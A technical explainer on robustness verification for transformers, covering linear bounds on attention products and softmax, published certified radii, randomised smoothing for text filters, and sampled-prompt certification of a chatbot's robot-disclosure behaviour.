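A transformer combines information from different words through self-attention. For every word, a self-attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ as the number of coordinates in a key, the output is

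$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so linear bounds pass through it without loss. In self-attention, both factors of each product depend on the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclose each product between two planes. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then neither $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ nor $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ can be negative. Multiplying these out gives

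$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1. The upper plane is then $x-y+1$. At $x=y=1$ it equals the true product, 1, but at $x=1$, $y=-1$ it allows 3 when the product is −1. A second upper plane, $y-x+1$, is exact at that point and off by 4 at $x=-1$, $y=1$. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of two upper bounds $a$ and $b$ is itself an upper bound, and

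$$\min(a,b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a-b),$$

so the verifier can enclose this ReLU between straight lines, as it does in other networks.

Softmax causes another loss of precision. Suppose two words both have the value 10 in some coordinate, and each word's attention weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The weights sum to 1, so the output is always 10. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 8 to 12. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for softmax, but leaves tight convex bounds for the products to future work.

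These errors add up quickly. In the larger networks that Shi and colleagues tested, each layer has four attention heads, which are parallel copies of the computation, with 64 coordinates each. For a 32-word sentence, a layer needs $32 \times 32 \times 4 \times 64 = 262{,}144$ products to compute the scores and as many again for the weighted averages. By comparison, the only nonlinear functions in a safeNLP classifier are 128 ReLUs. The first attention layer also spreads the uncertainty from changing one word to every position in the sentence.

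Splitting helps less than it does with ReLUs, because a product stays curved however finely the verifier divides the ranges.

### Proofs for small transformers

Shi and colleagues present their method as the first for verifying transformers. They tested it on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, the largest of which has roughly 1.6 million weights, not counting the word vectors. The input region is a ball around the vector of one word, or two in some experiments, while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. For each sentence, they look for the largest radius at which their bounds still prove that the label doesn't change.

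The table gives average radii for one changed word in Yelp reviews, measured as straight-line distances. The last column is the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the label, so the true safe radius can't exceed it.

| Layers | Proved with interval arithmetic | Proved by Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
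| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Interval arithmetic is useless after one layer. The planes do far better, but the radius they prove still falls from 48% of the upper limit with one layer to 7% with three. Most of this drop probably comes from the bounds rather than from the networks becoming more fragile, since the distance in the last column hardly changes.

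Shi and colleagues tested only ten sentences per network. They also simplified the networks by removing the part of layer normalisation that divides by the variation within a vector, because this division loosened the bounds. Accuracy stayed about the same, but a proof for the simplified network does not apply to a standard transformer. They left out BERT because the methods of the time couldn't bound it tightly.

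In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) present DeepT, which describes the region with an extended form of zonotope, and report average radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, write that DeepT is faster than the 2020 method without proving more. The two claims may refer to different versions of that method. Shi and colleagues describe one version that carries all bounds backwards through the network and a faster one that carries them forwards through the attention layers. On small networks, the faster version took about 25 seconds and the other took 140 to 180, with nearly the same radii.

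DeepT's other result matters more for a text benchmark because, as in the earlier work on word substitutions, the proof covers sentences that people can read. DeepT certified long sequences in which every word could change to any of its synonyms. Checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Six years after the first method, Huang, Wei and colleagues still tested networks of at most three layers. Their method mixes the two planes for each product and adjusts the mixture by gradient descent to suit the property. In the example above, an equal mixture gives an upper bound of 1 everywhere. Every mixture has the same average error, so the best one depends on where the network comes closest to a mistake. For three layers on Yelp, the method raised the average straight-line radius from 0.130 to 0.142. Each case needed about 15 radius tests. One test took up to 100 seconds,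 compared with 21 for the older method and the 20 seconds that safeNLP allows for an entire instance.

The paper's introduction claims that the new method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods can't. The experiments support only the weaker claim that it proves a larger radius in more than 85% of cases. If a benchmark fixed the radius in advance, a 9% gain would change the verdict only where the fixed radius lay between the radii that the old and new methods could prove.

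The older method's results also show why radii from different papers shouldn't be ranked together. On three-layer Yelp networks of the same dimensions, it proved an average radius of 0.072 in the original paper and 0.130 in this one. That difference is much larger than the improvement from 0.130 to 0.142. The two papers used different network weights and different sentences, and may have used different versions of the method.

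Liu, Zhang and Zhao include TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, among their ten transformers, and report more precise results than the 2020 method on most of their 1,400 tasks. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests models up to the size of GPT-2, a transformer with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. It checks whether the most likely next token stays the same when the input vectors change slightly. Part of its error bound is estimated from sampled points and multiplied by a safety factor, so the result isn't a strict proof. Some certificates were wrong with a factor of 1.5. Raising it to 2 produced no errors in the tests, though they could still occur elsewhere, and lowered the share certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Even a strict proof of this property would cover only one token, and a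 chatbot's reply can contain hundreds.

### Why a parameter count can mislead

The competition that includes safeNLP also has a benchmark for VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. VGG-16 has more parameters than BERT's base version and nearly 90 times as many as the largest transformer Shi and colleagues verified.

VGG-16 is manageable because its benchmark tightly restricts how the image may change. When an input can barely change, most ReLUs are stable, so they add computation but little uncertainty. A much smaller network can be harder to verify if the input region is wide or if the network multiplies uncertain quantities together.

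The limit of a few hundred thousand nodes that Casadio and colleagues gave in 2023 was never firm, since a benchmark from 2022 already used the much larger VGG-16 network. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts 13.6 million neurons in VGG-16 and uses it to test how fast a program can compute bounds on a graphics processor. But fast bounds can still be too loose to prove anything, so a claim that a verifier "scales" to some number of parameters should come with the input region and the share of properties proved.

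### Randomised smoothing for text

Randomised smoothing needs only the model's answers, not bounds on the network's layers, so it works even for a model that the tester can reach only over the internet. The tester makes many random edits of a sentence, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. The "smoothed" model returns the class with the highest probability over all the random edits.

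One version hides words. Suppose a user's question has ten words, and each random edit keeps three of them and masks the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that the original filter answers "positive" on such an edit. If an attacker replaces one of the ten words, the filter's input changes only when that word is among the three kept, which happens 30% of the time. The probability of "positive" can therefore fall by at most 0.3. As long as

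$$p - 0.3 > 0.5,$$

the smoothed filter still answers "positive", whichever word the attacker changes and whatever the new word is.

The tester has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 random edits as positive, $p$ is at least about 0.86 with 99.99% confidence. Since $0.86 - 0.3 = 0.56$, which is above 0.5, the certificate covers every change to a single word. If two words change, at least one of them is among the three kept in 53% of the edits, and $0.86 - 0.53 = 0.33$ is too low for the certificate to cover both changes.

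Keeping fewer words strengthens the certificate against changes but gives the filter less information. For "Are you a robot?", keeping only one of the four words still allows a drop of 0.25. The filter would therefore have to answer "positive" more than 75% of the time from a single word, although three of the four words are "are", "you" and "a".

For this question, the failure is correct, because a certificate against any one-word change would force the smoothed filter to treat "Are you a chump?" as a question about the chatbot's identity. To avoid this, the builder can replace words with random synonyms instead of masks, and certify only against changes from the same synonym lists. CluCERT does roughly this with ChatGPT-3.5.

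The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. The original filter can misclassify the unedited sentence even when the vote is correct. To use the guarantee, a developer has to deploy the vote, which in this example means running the model 1,000 times for each message. That is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of computation for a large language model. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". A thousand free-form replies may all be worded differently, so someone has to sort them into classes first.

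There is also a small chance that the estimate of $p$ was too high because the random edits happened to be easy. Casadio and colleagues put the usual chance of a wrong certificate from a probabilistic verifier at 0.01%. At that rate, certifying 10,000 sentences could produce about one false certificate. The deployed vote is also random, so it can occasionally differ from the ideal smoothed model even where the certificate is right.

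### Certification over a distribution of prompts

A developer may care more about how often the complete chatbot fails than about edits to one sentence. Certification over a distribution of prompts estimates that rate. The tester writes a specification, which consists of a program that generates random prompts and a rule for deciding whether a reply is acceptable. The tester then draws prompts independently, runs the model on each, and uses the number of failures to calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate.

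The R-U-A-Robot grammar could serve as a specification. It generates more than 100,000 ways to ask whether the listener is a robot, and the acceptable reply is always that the listener is a machine. Two existing frameworks use other kinds of prompts. QuaCer-C builds questions from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, so the right answer is known. LLMCert-B uses sets of prompts that differ only in a controlled detail, such as the group a person belongs to, and checks the replies for bias.

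Suppose a chatbot gives an acceptable reply to all 300 prompts drawn from the grammar. If its true failure rate were $q$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-q)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994.$$

If a model produces no failures on 300 prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. With three failures in 300, the upper bound would be about 2.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

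The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts, which is why 300 samples can support a statement about 100,000 strings. But if all those strings were equally likely, a failure rate just under 1% would still allow almost 1,000 of them to fail every time, and an attacker could search for them. Random samples can't guarantee an answer to every form of the question, as the strict reading of the disclosure laws would require.

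The result also depends on how often the program generates each kind of prompt. Since most strings from the R-U-A-Robot grammar are small edits of others, a test that samples every string with equal probability would mostly measure how the chatbot handles misspellings and similar changes. Weighting the grammar's rules by how often users choose each wording would give a different failure rate for the same chatbot.

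Judging the replies can introduce errors too. A chatbot might answer "I'm just someone who likes to help", and a program that searches for "I am human" would not count this as a failure. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, an upper bound of 1% on the detected failure rate means an upper bound of 1.25% on the true rate. The tester can estimate the judge's error rate by having people label a sample of replies, but the final interval should then include the uncertainty in that estimate.

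The 95% also assumes that the tester fixed the plan in advance and ran it once. A chatbot that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without an error. If a developer tests 20 such versions and publishes only the best result, that result has a 63% chance of being perfect. Sampling more prompts only when the first results look bad causes the same problem. A developer should choose among versions on one set of prompts and then certify the chosen version on a new set.

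### What a shared benchmark would have to fix

Papers can report exact proofs, smoothing certificates and sampled failure rates as "certified" percentages, but the three establish different things.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What can still fail | What the benchmark has to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proof | Every vector in a region | Sentences outside the region, or sentences inside it with the wrong label | Network weights, preprocessing, region, required class, time limit |
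| Randomised smoothing | Every permitted edit of a sentence, for the majority vote, except with a small stated probability | The original model, edits beyond the limit, or edits that change the meaning | Base model, random edits, permitted edits, number of samples, error probability |
| Sampled prompts | The average failure rate over prompts from one generator, with a stated confidence | Any particular prompt, and every prompt the generator rarely or never produces | Generator and its weights, judge, model version and settings, sample size, confidence level |

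For a disclosure filter, the guarantees can complement each other. The developer could verify the small classifier and also sample prompts for the complete chatbot, which tests the encoder, classifier and final reply together. Sampling could reveal a mistake such as Alexa's aurora borealis answer, which no proof about the classifier can detect. But multiplying or averaging the two percentages would not give the probability that the chatbot discloses what it is.

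Sampling prompts also changes what a benchmark compares. VNN-COMP compares verifiers on a fixed set of networks. With sampled prompts, the confidence interval comes from a standard formula, and anyone can narrow it by drawing more samples, so a benchmark can't treat a narrow interval as evidence of a better method. It is more natural to compare the language models, testing each on the same number of prompts, and preferably on the same prompts so that none gets an easier set.

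Researchers can compare smoothing methods by fixing the base model and the number of model calls, then measuring how many edits each method certifies. They can also fix the method and compare base models. Letting everyone choose both the model and the method would repeat the problem with the certified accuracies for word substitutions.

A benchmark for commercial chatbots also has to account for models that change. The ONNX file of a safeNLP classifier will contain the same network years later, but a company may update or withdraw a model that people can reach only through its service. The benchmark's organizers would need to record the exact version and the date, and keep every prompt and reply so that others can check the judging. They would also need fresh prompts for each round. A generator can produce those with almost no effort, but if its code is public, developers can use it to make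 as many training examples as they like. A low failure rate may then show only that a model has learned that generator's phrasings.
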